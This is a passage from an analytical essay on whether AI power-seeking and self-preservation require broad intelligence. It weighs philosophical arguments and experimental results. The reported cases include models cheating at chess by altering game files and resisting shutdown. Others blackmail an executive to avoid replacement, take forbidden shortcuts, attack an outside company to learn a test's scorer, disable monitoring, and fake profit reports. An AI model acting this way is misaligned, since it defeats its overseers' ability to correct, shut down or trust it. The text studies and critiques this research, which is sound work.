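If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first premise is the problem. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person but threatens nobody, because it represents nothing outside the game. It would have to move outside the "frame" of the game to represent that its power supply matters, and Müller and Cannon consider the ability to move between frames a feature of general intelligence.

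Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary "AlphaGo+++". In the usual story, this system can work out that it can't win once someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet it apparently can't work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. Their challenge to instrumental convergence is that any system broad enough to see the point of staying on should also be broad enough to question the goal it is staying on for.

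The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal. But it needs a standard to decide whether another goal would be better, and the standard it has is its present goal. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would decide whether to protect ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to, and usually keeping its present goal leads to more.

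Häggström also describes an exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the paperclip system unless it adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The system changes its goal for the sake of paperclips. Häggström says he would struggle to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

He answers the charge of arbitrariness by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A thought is *weakly* accessible to a system if the system can consider whether the thought is true, and *strongly* accessible if the system can also conclude that it is. A very intelligent system can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that it is. It can also consider whether killing everyone has "negative utility", but if it measures utility only in games of Go won, it will conclude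 that killing everyone does not. It could also learn that killing people breaks the Ten Commandments and not care about breaking them.

Cannon invited criticism of the paper in a LessWrong post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, and one commenter replied with a thought experiment. Suppose you are certain that everyone you know is in a secret prison, that the "people" around you are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if White wins a particular game of Go. You would bribe Black, protect your own life and try to gain influence. You could still think about honour and promises, but they would seem irrelevant except where your reputation affected the game.

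The line Müller and Cannon call arbitrary therefore has a rationale. An off switch affects the chance of winning, and honour usually doesn't. To step outside the frame of the game, a system needs a wider model of what affects the result. Even the warehouse robot's small model was wide enough once it included the log and the operator. To question its final goal, a system needs a standard to judge that goal by, and it could know every ethical theory and still have no such standard other than the goal itself.

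Häggström's reply assumes that an agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has beforehand, but Southan, Ward and Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Häggström concedes that his reply would fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them makes it act on them. He doubts that all three are true but doesn't rule it out. He also admits that his defence of fixed goals is somewhat circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

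Humans are the only available evidence about general intelligence and goals, and they partly support both sides. People do revise their goals, as Müller and Cannon stress. But another commenter on Cannon's post pointed out that Andrew Wiles, who spent years proving Fermat's last theorem, and a Buddhist seeking nirvana are both generally intelligent and stick to very different aims. General intelligence seems to let people reflect on their goals without leading them all to the same conclusion.

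### Problems that nobody listed in advance

Müller and Cannon give a more practical argument for generality that doesn't depend on ethics. They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier has the same problem throughout the battle, which is to follow orders and stay alive, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is as the situation changes.

An agent that tries to protect itself in the open world seems to be in the general's position. Suppose it copies itself to a rented server. The rent falls due, a technician emails to ask about the unusual traffic, and the hosting company changes its terms. This suggests the following argument:

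1. Protecting oneself or gaining influence in an open world raises problems in many domains, and nobody can list them all beforehand.
2. A narrow system can reliably solve only the problems in its own domain.
3. Its attempt will therefore probably fail.
4. A costly attempt that will probably fail isn't worth making.

On this argument, only a general system would find the attempt worthwhile. This claim concerns what is rational to pursue, not what is useful. Even a foot soldier has a reason to stay alive, because soldiers must be alive to follow orders.

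The argument has some force, because the risk of failure compounds across steps. Suppose an attempt has ten steps and fails if any step fails. A generalist that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has a 60% chance overall (0.95¹⁰). A specialist might succeed 99% of the time at six steps within its domain but only 70% of the time at the other four. Its overall chance is 23%, although it is better than the generalist at most of the steps.

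In the equipment example, the success threshold is about 56% if failure ends all output and about 11% if it only wastes the time spent.

| System | Chance of completing all ten steps | Worth trying if failure ends all output? | Worth trying if failure only wastes time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, 95% at every step | 60% | Yes | Yes |
| Specialist, six steps in its domain | 23% | No | Yes |
| Specialist, all ten steps in its domain | 90% | Yes | Yes |

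The fourth premise therefore depends on the cost of failure and on whether the agent can try again. If the first specialist can repeat any failed step once, its chance of success at each unfamiliar step rises from 70% to 91%, and its overall chance rises to about 69%. A patient agent can make up for a lack of breadth if its mistakes are recoverable.

The last row is a problem for the second premise. Some domains are sources of power, as Carlsmith notes of hacking, and a specialist in one of them may meet few problems outside it. A system that is very good at breaking into computers might never need to answer the technician's email, because it could delete it or move to another machine, whereas a very good theorem prover has no such advantage. So a narrow system's specialty can matter more than how narrow it is. A specialist in finance could also pay people to do what it can't, though it would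 have to know that it needed them.

The premises also leave out what the agent *believes* about its chances. A narrow system may not represent the problems that would make it fail. If its model contains only the six steps it is good at, it will estimate its chance of success at 94% and go ahead. Lack of breadth can therefore make an attempt more likely to fail without making it less likely to happen.

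Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead locates the danger in any sufficiently strong search for plans that steer the world towards a particular outcome. Such a search looks for ways around obstacles, including people who might intervene. He therefore thinks it makes little difference whether the system acts on the plan or hands it to someone else.

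Chess engines lend this view some support. Their search routinely handles positions that no programmer foresaw, and it does so without general intelligence. But an engine has the rules of chess, which determine exactly what each move will do, whereas nobody has written comparable rules for dealing with a suspicious technician. Yudkowsky's view weakens the case for generality as such, but a search that steers the world still needs a model of the parts it steers.

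### Broad ability without a broad agent

Another argument is that AI as a whole will become very general, but no single agent has to. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) expects advanced AI to consist of "comprehensive AI services", each of which performs a task such as translating documents or designing a component. One of these tasks is developing new services, so the collection can come to cover almost any task without any part becoming a general agent.

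His argument has three main steps. First, practical tasks are, or can be, bounded in scope and duration. Second, a system with a bounded task need not have any use for power or for its own survival once the task is over. Third, a collection of such systems isn't equivalent to a single agent that maximises one utility function, even if each system behaves like a rational agent within its own task. If all three hold, general ability doesn't imply convergent incentives.

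Translation is Drexler's example of a safe service. The best possible translator would know an enormous amount about the world, because knowledge of medicine or law helps with medical and legal texts, but its task would only be to translate the passage it is given. Drexler therefore rejects the idea that keeping a system's task small requires keeping its knowledge small. He also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can serve any goal, he argues, it can serve goals for which the usual convergent means are worthless.

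The step from the parts to the whole is the least secure. In the loan experiment, short-sighted parts together behaved like a far-sighted system. Something similar could happen in a large collection of services. Suppose a company uses one service to write contracts and another to develop improved versions of it, and the second keeps whichever version brings in the most revenue. One version writes contracts that make it expensive for customers to switch to a different AI system. Revenue rises, so the second service keeps that version. The collection has become harder to replace, though no service had this as its goal.

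Drexler allows for cases like this. He writes that convergent goals can arise as "tropisms", like a plant's growth towards light, and distinguishes systems with tropisms from agents with a will. That distinction may not reassure someone trying to replace the company's system. He also says that the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour need further study, and that his approach mitigates but doesn't solve the problem of controlling general agents.

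Developers may build general agents anyway. Drexler argues that these agents offer no compelling value beyond what services can provide. That is plausible for someone who wants a translation or a bridge design, but less so for someone who wants an AI system to earn them money with little supervision. Four years after the report, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that its conceptual model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. A language model that answers one question at a time looks like a service, but the same model becomes the core of an agent when developers give it tools and let it continue from one step to the next.

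In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would have a very broad model of the world but, by design, no agency. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, without pursuing goals in the world. People could use it to speed up research, check what AI agents are about to do, and help build more intelligent systems safely.

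A predictor can acquire an incentive to influence the world if its predictions affect what happens. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a run on a bank, but publishing a forecast of a run would raise this to 95%. A system that scores a point for each correct forecast does best to predict the run, because it will then be right 95% of the time, compared with 70% if it predicts no run and the chance stays at 30%. The forecast influences depositors' behaviour, which determines the score, so there is an instrumental control incentive on that behaviour.

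Bengio and colleagues propose several precautions, including making the training objective independent of the system's interactions with the world and restricting the system to counterfactual queries. Such a query might ask how likely a run would be if nobody saw the forecast. The system then does best to predict no run, because a forecast nobody sees cannot cause one. Like Everitt and colleagues' repair for recommenders, this removes the incentive without making the system less knowledgeable.

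The Scientist AI's design doesn't prevent someone from building an agent around it. A short program could query it for the action that would most increase a company's profits over the next ten years, take that action, report the result and repeat. The Scientist AI would still have no goal of its own. But the combined system would have the Scientist AI's model, the program's access to the world and the goal of increasing profits, which together may be enough to give it an incentive to keep the program running.

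Yudkowsky's objection applies to the answers too, since finding the most profitable plan requires searching through plans. The reply is that a system with no goal of its own has no reason to hide a plan's side effects, so the company could ask about them. The company could also use a second copy of the system to block any action too likely to cause harm. But the company would have to choose to take these precautions, and a competitor that skipped them might earn more.

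### Does broad training produce safer goals?

Thorstad argues that breadth could make AI systems safer. He starts from the claim that a slightly wrong goal isn't enough for catastrophe. A system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not worrying. He suggests two ways a goal could be wrong enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In *rapid swamping*, the system values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm. For instance, if a system values each cured patient at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000,000, it will rate a plan that disempowers everyone but cures two million people as good overall.

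Thorstad then asks whether training is likely to produce such goals, and argues that the best-known examples of goals going wrong come from very simple systems. One agent learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests elsewhere. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become rarer and less extreme as systems become more capable and train in a wider range of environments. A language model trained on text about nearly every area of human knowledge can easily explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake.

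In one of Russell's examples, a superintelligent system is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. As an illustration, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he describes as far from the best model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the same sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. It also rejected the key-hoarding strategy.

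These answers are good evidence that the model understands what people mean by such a request. A system that receives its goals in ordinary language is less likely to cause the disaster in Russell's story if it reads "cure cancer" as a sensible person would. The risk would be much greater if a programmer had to write the goal as a formula.

The model's answers are weaker evidence about what it would do. Thorstad asked about an obviously monstrous plan, and the model had nothing to gain by adopting it. A system that cared only about paperclips could give the same answers. A commenter on Cannon's post made the general point that agents can consider any proposition without being "moved by" it. In Häggström's terms, the answers show that the moral reasons are accessible to the model, but not that they determine its choices.

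Training can also reward something that a system knows its designers don't want. We have no reason to think the model that learned to set itself very easy programming tests had misunderstood what tests are for. Breadth helps with errors of interpretation, like the key collector's, but it doesn't stop training from strengthening whatever earns a high score.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics of their work on how humanity might survive AI, cite tests in which frontier models tried to escape oversight or prevent their own replacement. These models were at least as broadly trained as the one Thorstad questioned, so breadth doesn't guarantee good behaviour. But the tests don't contradict his narrower claim that no known case of a goal going wrong comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

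Understanding the goal accurately also doesn't remove the instrumental incentive. A system that wants to cure cancer, and understands perfectly what this should involve, still has a reason to stay in operation and to want more computers. It differs from Russell's system in the means it is willing to use. The broad training that teaches it about ethics also teaches it about off switches, operators and computer security. If Thorstad is right, breadth makes a system better at recognising opportunities for power but less willing to take the worst of them, and the balance between these effects could vary between systems.

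### What picks the plan

Turner, whose theorems are the usual formal support for instrumental convergence, has since argued that nobody can derive dangerous behaviour from the set of possible plans alone. He distinguishes instrumental convergence, in which most goals give an AI reason to take similar actions, from *success-conditioned convergence*, in which most of the plans that would achieve a hard task, such as a major scientific advance, involve the AI behaving dangerously. Yudkowsky's view of plan search is closer to success-conditioned convergence, because it starts from the difficulty of the task rather than from a range of goals.

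Turner thinks both claims depend on what he calls "AI psychology", meaning anything that affects how a system decides what to do next, including its goals, rules of thumb and search method. The world determines which plans are possible and how likely each is to succeed, but something in the system has to choose between them.

Suppose an AI system needs more computing power to develop a drug. Breaking into other people's computers would give the project a 90% chance of success, and applying for more computers would give it an 80% chance. A system that always picks the plan with the highest chance of success will break in, while one that first rules out theft will apply, even if both have the same skills, knowledge and horizon.

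The difference of 10 percentage points is the "alignment tax", the amount of success that the system gives up by acting safely. The size of the tax depends on the world, and the system's psychology determines whether the system accepts that loss. If no safe plan has any chance of working, the danger lies in attempting the task at all, but any danger comes from how the system chooses when a safe plan works just as well as the dangerous one.

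More breadth could change the figures in either direction. A system that is better at writing applications might raise the safe plan's chance to 89%, while one that is better at hacking might raise the dangerous plan's to 99%. The environment can change them too. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that power-seeking is more likely to end in catastrophe if people constantly destroy and replace AI systems and routinely frustrate their goals. If the owners in the example refused every application, the safe plan's chance might fall to 10%, and the tax would be 80 points. Even then, a system that never steals would still submit an application. Breadth, a longer horizon and a better model don't determine which plan a system picks, because none of them determines how it weighs success against everything else.

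One commenter objected that Turner's point is true in principle but may not matter much in practice. If nearly all the programs that would lead to some very advanced technology would also kill everyone, that could be a good first explanation of why a particular AI project ended badly, even though its designers could have written one of the rare safe programs.

The commenter compared this with closing a gap between two containers of gas. Nobody expects to end up with more than 55% of the particles on the left, because so few arrangements put that many there. With 100 particles, the chance is about 14%, but with 10,000 it is less than one in 10²³. Someone could get this result with a device that tracked every particle and opened the gap only for those moving left. The possibility of such a device doesn't make the odds a bad explanation of what happens when an ordinary person closes the gap.

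Turner replied that the danger still depends on how people arrive at a program, not only on the space of programs. The commenter accepted that AI might turn out to be unlike the gas, but said that the possibility of safe designs isn't enough to show this.

They disagree mainly about how selective training is. A developer who rejects every version of a system that steals computers acts somewhat like the device, at least for thefts the developer can detect. But training hasn't directly separated safe options from dangerous ones when a plan never came up or the developer couldn't recognise it as harmful. The outcome then depends on how well the system extends what it learned from other cases.

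## What experiments on present AI agents show

Researchers have put language models in many situations where avoiding shutdown, cheating or taking resources would help them finish a job, and have counted how often the models do these things. People often cite the results as evidence for instrumental convergence, but very few of the experiments can show how much cognitive breadth it requires. To show that, an experiment has to change one kind of breadth and hold the others constant.

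### Beating a chess engine

The closest thing to a matched pair comes from a 2025 chess experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. Palisade told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some models changed the recorded position in their favour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to do this in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8%.

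Stockfish has the same aim and never cheats.

| | Stockfish | Language models in Palisade's test |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | One game | Most subjects people write about |
| Model scope | Board and rules | The board, and also files and programs |
| Action scope | Legal moves | Commands on the computer |
| Goal scope | The current game | The current game |
| Planning horizon | Many moves | Shorter in chess, otherwise unknown |

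Stockfish and its opponents differ in generality, model scope and action scope, so comparing them can't establish which of these matters, though an agent whose model covered only legal moves couldn't have cheated in this way. The comparison does confirm that a long planning horizon isn't enough to produce such cheating, since Stockfish looks much further ahead in the game than its opponents did.

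o3 and R1 are both broad models and both had access to the computer, but one tried to cheat about nine times as often as the other, so breadth doesn't explain the difference.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute accept the figure for o3 but criticise how Palisade defined a hack. Palisade counted unexpected chess moves because the model might be trying to confuse the engine, but it might just be playing badly. They also note that models cheated more when told in the prompt that they couldn't win by normal play. This gives the model new information, but the model could also take it as a hint that the user wants something other than normal play.

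Summerfield and colleagues make a wider criticism of research on scheming AI. They compare it with the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, when researchers relied on striking anecdotes and unknowingly prompted the animals to make the right signs. They argue that many experiments on scheming lack a control condition that would rule out more mundane explanations, such as a model following what it takes to be its instructions. They don't claim that AI systems can't scheme.

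### Maths problems and a shutdown command

Instructions mattered a great deal in Palisade's best-known study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad (2026) describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems and run a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

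The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

Accounts differ on how often Grok 4 resisted shutdown when instructed to allow it, so no single figure is safe to rely on. Thorstad reports that it still resisted in 2% of runs when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, puts the figure under the strongest instruction at about 90%. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives rates of up to 97% for some models, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt, which may explain the difference.

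Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were simply unclear. The prompt told the models to finish the problems and to allow shutdown, but they couldn't do both. The researchers built a similar test and ran it mainly on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. With a warning like Palisade's, Gemini complied immediately in 84% of runs. When the prompt said that shutdown took precedence and explained which command to run, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It did so even when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it and that it would be wiped. The clearer instructions had the same effect on o3 and the smaller o4-mini.

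Another problem is that Gemini may have treated the shutdown message as part of a puzzle to solve. In a third of the runs where it didn't comply at once, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the message was part of the challenge. Among the smaller number of runs where it didn't comply at once after the user had warned it about shutdown, the share was 89%.

These results are strong evidence against a general drive to survive, at least one that would override clear instructions, but they don't rule out an instrumental explanation. A model that wants to finish the problems has a reason to stay on, and an instruction that puts shutdown first changes what it is trying to do. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also asked for shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. An instrumental explanation predicts this, since staying on no longer helped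 the model finish the problems.

But unclear instructions could also explain this result, because the two instructions no longer conflicted. Summerfield and colleagues give the example of a model that is told to recommend dessert A and also told that dessert B is better. The model might waver between them, and nobody would call that a threat to humanity. A better control would keep the conflicting instructions but make staying on useless, for instance by telling the model that another copy would submit the remaining answers.

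If the resistance was instrumental, it required very little foresight. The models only had to see that resisting would let them give a few more answers, a few commands later. They didn't have to work out that they would be shut down, because they received a message explaining what would cause it and when. Their situation resembles that of the warehouse robot whose small model of the world happened to include the log and the operator. Unlike the robot, the models could read the message and think of a response, but the experiment can't show how much of their general knowledge they needed to do this.

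Thorstad adds that this is one study of one harmless task, and that when the instructions are clear, most of the resistance comes from one of the thirteen models. He thinks most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread resistance.

*ShutdownMod* (2026), a newer test, adds shutdown requests to more ordinary work: software engineering tasks from three datasets. It covers seven models. It measures whether an agent complies with a shutdown request, but not whether it tries to prevent one, so an agent that persuaded its operator not to ask would score as fully compliant. This omission matters for questions about planning horizon, because preventing a request takes more foresight than ignoring one.

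### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) left models more to work out for themselves. It gave 16 models from several companies an ordinary business task and access to company email at a simulated firm. From the emails, a model could learn that an executive who was having an affair planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. According to *The Law of Stop*, the leading models blackmailed the executive in 79% to 96% of runs.

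To do this, a model had to connect two facts from different emails and predict how a person would react to a threat. That required a broader understanding of the world than the maths test did, including an understanding of embarrassment, but the model still had to plan only an afternoon ahead.

Summerfield and colleagues object that the scenario left the model no other way to reach its goal, put it under strong pressure and encouraged the unethical choice in other ways. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster reveals little about how the actor behaves at home. Role-play is hard to rule out because fiction is full of machines that resist being shut down. However, Chin reports that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when it treated the situation as real in its reasoning than when it treated it as a test. This makes it less likely that the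 model was only role-playing, although it could also have called the situation real as part of the role-play.

Anthropic also ran a version in which the models had no stated goal and the replacement system had the same priorities as they did. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This result fits instrumental convergence less well than the original version does, though people sometimes cite it as the most worrying in the study. As with the backup robot in the warehouse, a competent replacement with the same goal removes most of the reason to stay on. Some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about the replacement, which would restore part of that reason. Others asserted that self-preservation was important. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes.

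Fortune (2026) describes research at the University of California in which models acted to preserve *other* models, and did so more often when they knew that others were present. The researchers suggest that the models could be copying human concern for loved ones and strangers. A model gains no obvious advantage for its own task by protecting another model, so imitation explains this behaviour more easily than an instrumental incentive does. If imitation is responsible, broad training matters because it supplies examples to copy, which is a reason that none of the theoretical arguments gives.

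Developers can train models not to blackmail. Chin writes that Anthropic reduced the blackmail rate on its test from 65% to 19% by training Claude on safety principles and on stories about well-behaved AI, and that recent Claude models are at or near zero. There is no reason to think these models know less about shutdown or extramarital affairs than earlier ones did. But Chin adds that Anthropic found other kinds of misconduct in later tests, so a model that scores low on one well-known scenario may still misbehave in others.

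### Does general ability predict self-preservation?

If self-preservation depended on general ability, more able models should show more of it. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, compared 23 models using a test that requires no threats. Each model receives benchmark scores for an old AI system and a slightly better new one, and recommends whether to upgrade, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing the old system but replacing it when playing the new one.

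Most models did this in more than 40% of the 1,000 scenarios. They invented costs of switching when playing the old system and dismissed the same costs when playing the new one. The rates were only weakly related to scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that the researchers used to measure general ability.

| Model | Score on science questions | Self-preserving reversals |
|---|---|---|
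| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 35.4% | 76.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast (without reasoning) | 85.7% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 85.6% | 20.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.4% | 3.5% |

Across all 23 models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.2, which is too weak to mean much in a group this small.

More reasoning reduced the bias. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it fell from 69.8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37.9% at the highest. Switching on reasoning for the small model Qwen3-8B reduced it from 85.6% to 41.6%. If an agent's goal is good performance, a better successor serves that goal, so careful instrumental reasoning should often favour the upgrade over self-preservation. Migliarini and colleagues may have measured something closer to advocacy, in which a model argues for whichever side the prompt puts it on.

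The experiment also provides little evidence about generality itself, because a truly narrow system couldn't take the test. It compares only broad systems that are better or worse at difficult questions. Even a model that answers only a third of the science questions correctly can write a poem, summarise a contract and discuss chess.

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues (2025) compared language models trained in different ways to test whether reinforcement learning makes them more likely to pursue instrumental goals. It might, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and longer training tasks can reward preparation. But it can also make a model more capable and more persistent, so a difference between two models wouldn't show which change was responsible. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) say the test measures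 a mixture of what models can do and what they tend to do, and they see a need for tests that vary the incentive itself.

### Changing whether the shortcut helps

Their own benchmark does this. It consists of seven office-like computer tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or finishing an analysis before a machine is taken out of use. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team or interfering with the controls that shut the machine down. The prompt never mentions the shortcut. A program checks the computer's final state to see whether the agent used it, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote about its motives.

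Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tested ten models on eight versions of every task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. Agents took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Six of the eight versions give these results, with 210 runs in each:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, but the prompt calls success critical | 4 | 1.9% |
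| Vague rules about the shortcut | 14 | 6.7% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

The two versions that permit the shortcut are the most relevant to instrumental convergence. They differ only in whether the shortcut helps, and agents almost never take it when it doesn't. The shutdown test lacks this comparison, which works like removing the interruption cell from the gridworld. The result is good evidence that these agents take such shortcuts because they are useful, and not just because they are available. Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference.

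Blocking the official route had the largest effect. Agents seldom broke a rule when they could do the job without breaking it. In the clearest cases, most agents tried the official procedure first and turned to the shortcut when that failed. The researchers caution that the results of this version also depend on how each task blocks the route, so the effect may be larger or smaller in other settings.

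Even then, most agents accepted failure. In one task, following the official steps left a budget 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5, with the same information, tools and incentive, reported the shortfall and stopped. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 accounted for none. As in the earlier argument about what determines an agent's plan, only some agents act on an incentive they all share.

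The benchmark avoids several of the earlier problems. The stakes are low, none of the tasks involves an affair, and only 11 transcripts contained clear signs that the model suspected a test, though a model could suspect one without writing it down. But all the tasks are short, and all the models have broad abilities. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the shortcuts are ordinary rule-breaking, not the pursuit of survival or resources that Omohundro and Bostrom describe.

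### A limited goal with wide effects

In all these experiments, the agents had small goals. They wanted to win one game, finish one list of problems or keep one service running. An incident in July 2026 suggests that such modest goals can lead to drastic behaviour outside the laboratory too. OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not stealing the answers.

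The agents had the limited goal of getting a passing score, and information about the scorer was a means to it. So an agent can attack an outside company without a goal about the whole world or the distant future. These agents did need a wide action scope, which they had in practice, whatever their developer intended.

The conclusion about motive is based largely on what the agents wrote in their reasoning and to one another. There was too much material for people to read, so METR also left much of the analysis to AI tools that it describes as often unreliable. The agents were general-purpose models, so the incident, like the experiments, does little to show whether an AI specialized in computer security would have done the same.

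### How long a task takes and how far ahead a model plans

Planning horizon should be easier to study, because METR already publishes a "time horizon" for AI models. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) defines this as the length of task that an agent can complete with a fixed reliability, such as 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that time horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024.

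The hours in these figures are how long a skilled person would take to do the task. They don't show that Claude Mythos Preview plans 16 hours ahead, or that it cares about what happens 16 hours from now. Translating a long manual might take a person two days but require hardly any planning, because it can be done one paragraph at a time. A chess move can take a few seconds and depend on a sequence twenty moves long. A model could therefore have a long time horizon in METR's sense and a short planning horizon, or the reverse.

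The number of steps in a run is no better a measure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that repeated mistakes can turn a twenty-operation job into an eighty-operation one. It describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two actions changed anything outside the agent. One renamed an account, and the other sent a message to the wrong person. According to *The Horizon Gap*, the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better "harness", the program that gives it tools and manages its memory. A longer time horizon may therefore come from better memory management rather than more foresight.

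METR's measurements are still relevant, but they bear more on whether an agent could follow through on an incentive than on whether it has one. An agent that loses track of its work after ten minutes can't carry out a plan that takes a day, even if it has a strong incentive to do so.

A more direct approach is to look for plans inside the model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B on a navigation task with four possible moves. The researchers trained small programs called probes to predict the model's coming moves from its internal activity. Guessing gets one move right 25% of the time and three in a row less than 2% of the time. The simplest probe predicted the next move with 45.5% accuracy before the model wrote out its reasoning and 50.6% afterwards. All the probes beat guessing over short sequences of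 moves, but the simplest one's accuracy dropped quickly as the sequences got longer.

The probes could also estimate roughly how long the whole route would be. The researchers take this as evidence of a coarse plan that extends beyond the next action. The model's activity seemed to contain clearer information about the next step after it wrote out its reasoning, but more information about the longer route beforehand. Methods like this could eventually provide a measure of planning depth to compare with a model's behaviour. So far, this one has been used only on a small model navigating a simple environment, where nobody could switch it off.

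Researchers can also change the horizon in the task itself. *CEO-Bench* (2026) has agents manage a simulated company and tells them to maximise its cash balance. One comparison shortens the simulation from 500 days to 50. The argument about building equipment implies that agents with 500 days should have more reason to acquire resources early and protect their position. But the comparison reports only cash, not whether they did so. No model finished the 50-day version with more cash than it started with, and agents that can't yet make a profit in that time are poor subjects for testing whether they would give up profit now for influence later.

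An older experiment changed the time horizon in the prompt, though probably not on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, told models "Make sure that you achieve your goal in the long term" and added that nothing else mattered. Chin reports that OpenAI's o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of these tests, and in less than 1% without these instructions. The longer horizon could be part of the reason, but so could the instruction that nothing else mattered, which could have the same effect on an agent that looked only a few steps ahead.

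### Comparisons that are missing

The MONA experiments remain the best test of horizon, but the agent that learned to block a camera was narrow, and the language-model tasks had only two steps and no off switch. In the studies described here, nobody trained one language model for short-term results and a matched one for long-term results, and then gave both the chance to avoid shutdown or gather resources.

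Model scope would be easier to test. Researchers could run Anthropic's scenario with the email about the shutdown, the email about the affair, both or neither, and add a version in which the model learns that *some* system will go offline but not that it is that system. This last version would separate the effect of general knowledge from that of situational awareness. It might also help show whether the model is imitating stories about threatened machines, since an imitating model might react to any machine's shutdown, while one with an instrumental reason should react mainly to its own. The peer-preservation research suggests that the two may be hard to tell apart.

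To test the effect of action scope, researchers could give the same model the same bad news but different tools. One version could only give advice, another could send email, and a third could run commands. In *CEO-Bench*, changing only the harness around a model greatly changed how its agents behaved, including how many actions they took each simulated day, so the results may be surprising. If an agent attempted nothing, researchers would have to determine whether it lacked the incentive or the means. Asking the advice-only version for a plan could help.

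Generality is the hardest property to isolate, because nearly every system in these studies started as a model trained on text about almost everything, and giving it a narrow job doesn't make it a narrow system. In one case study that *The Law of Stop* cites, financial agents that faced dismissal faked their profit reports. An agent that understood only prices probably wouldn't have thought to do that. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. They treat generality, autonomy and the complexity of goals as aspects of one property, "agency", and found little evidence about it beyond narrow experimental settings.

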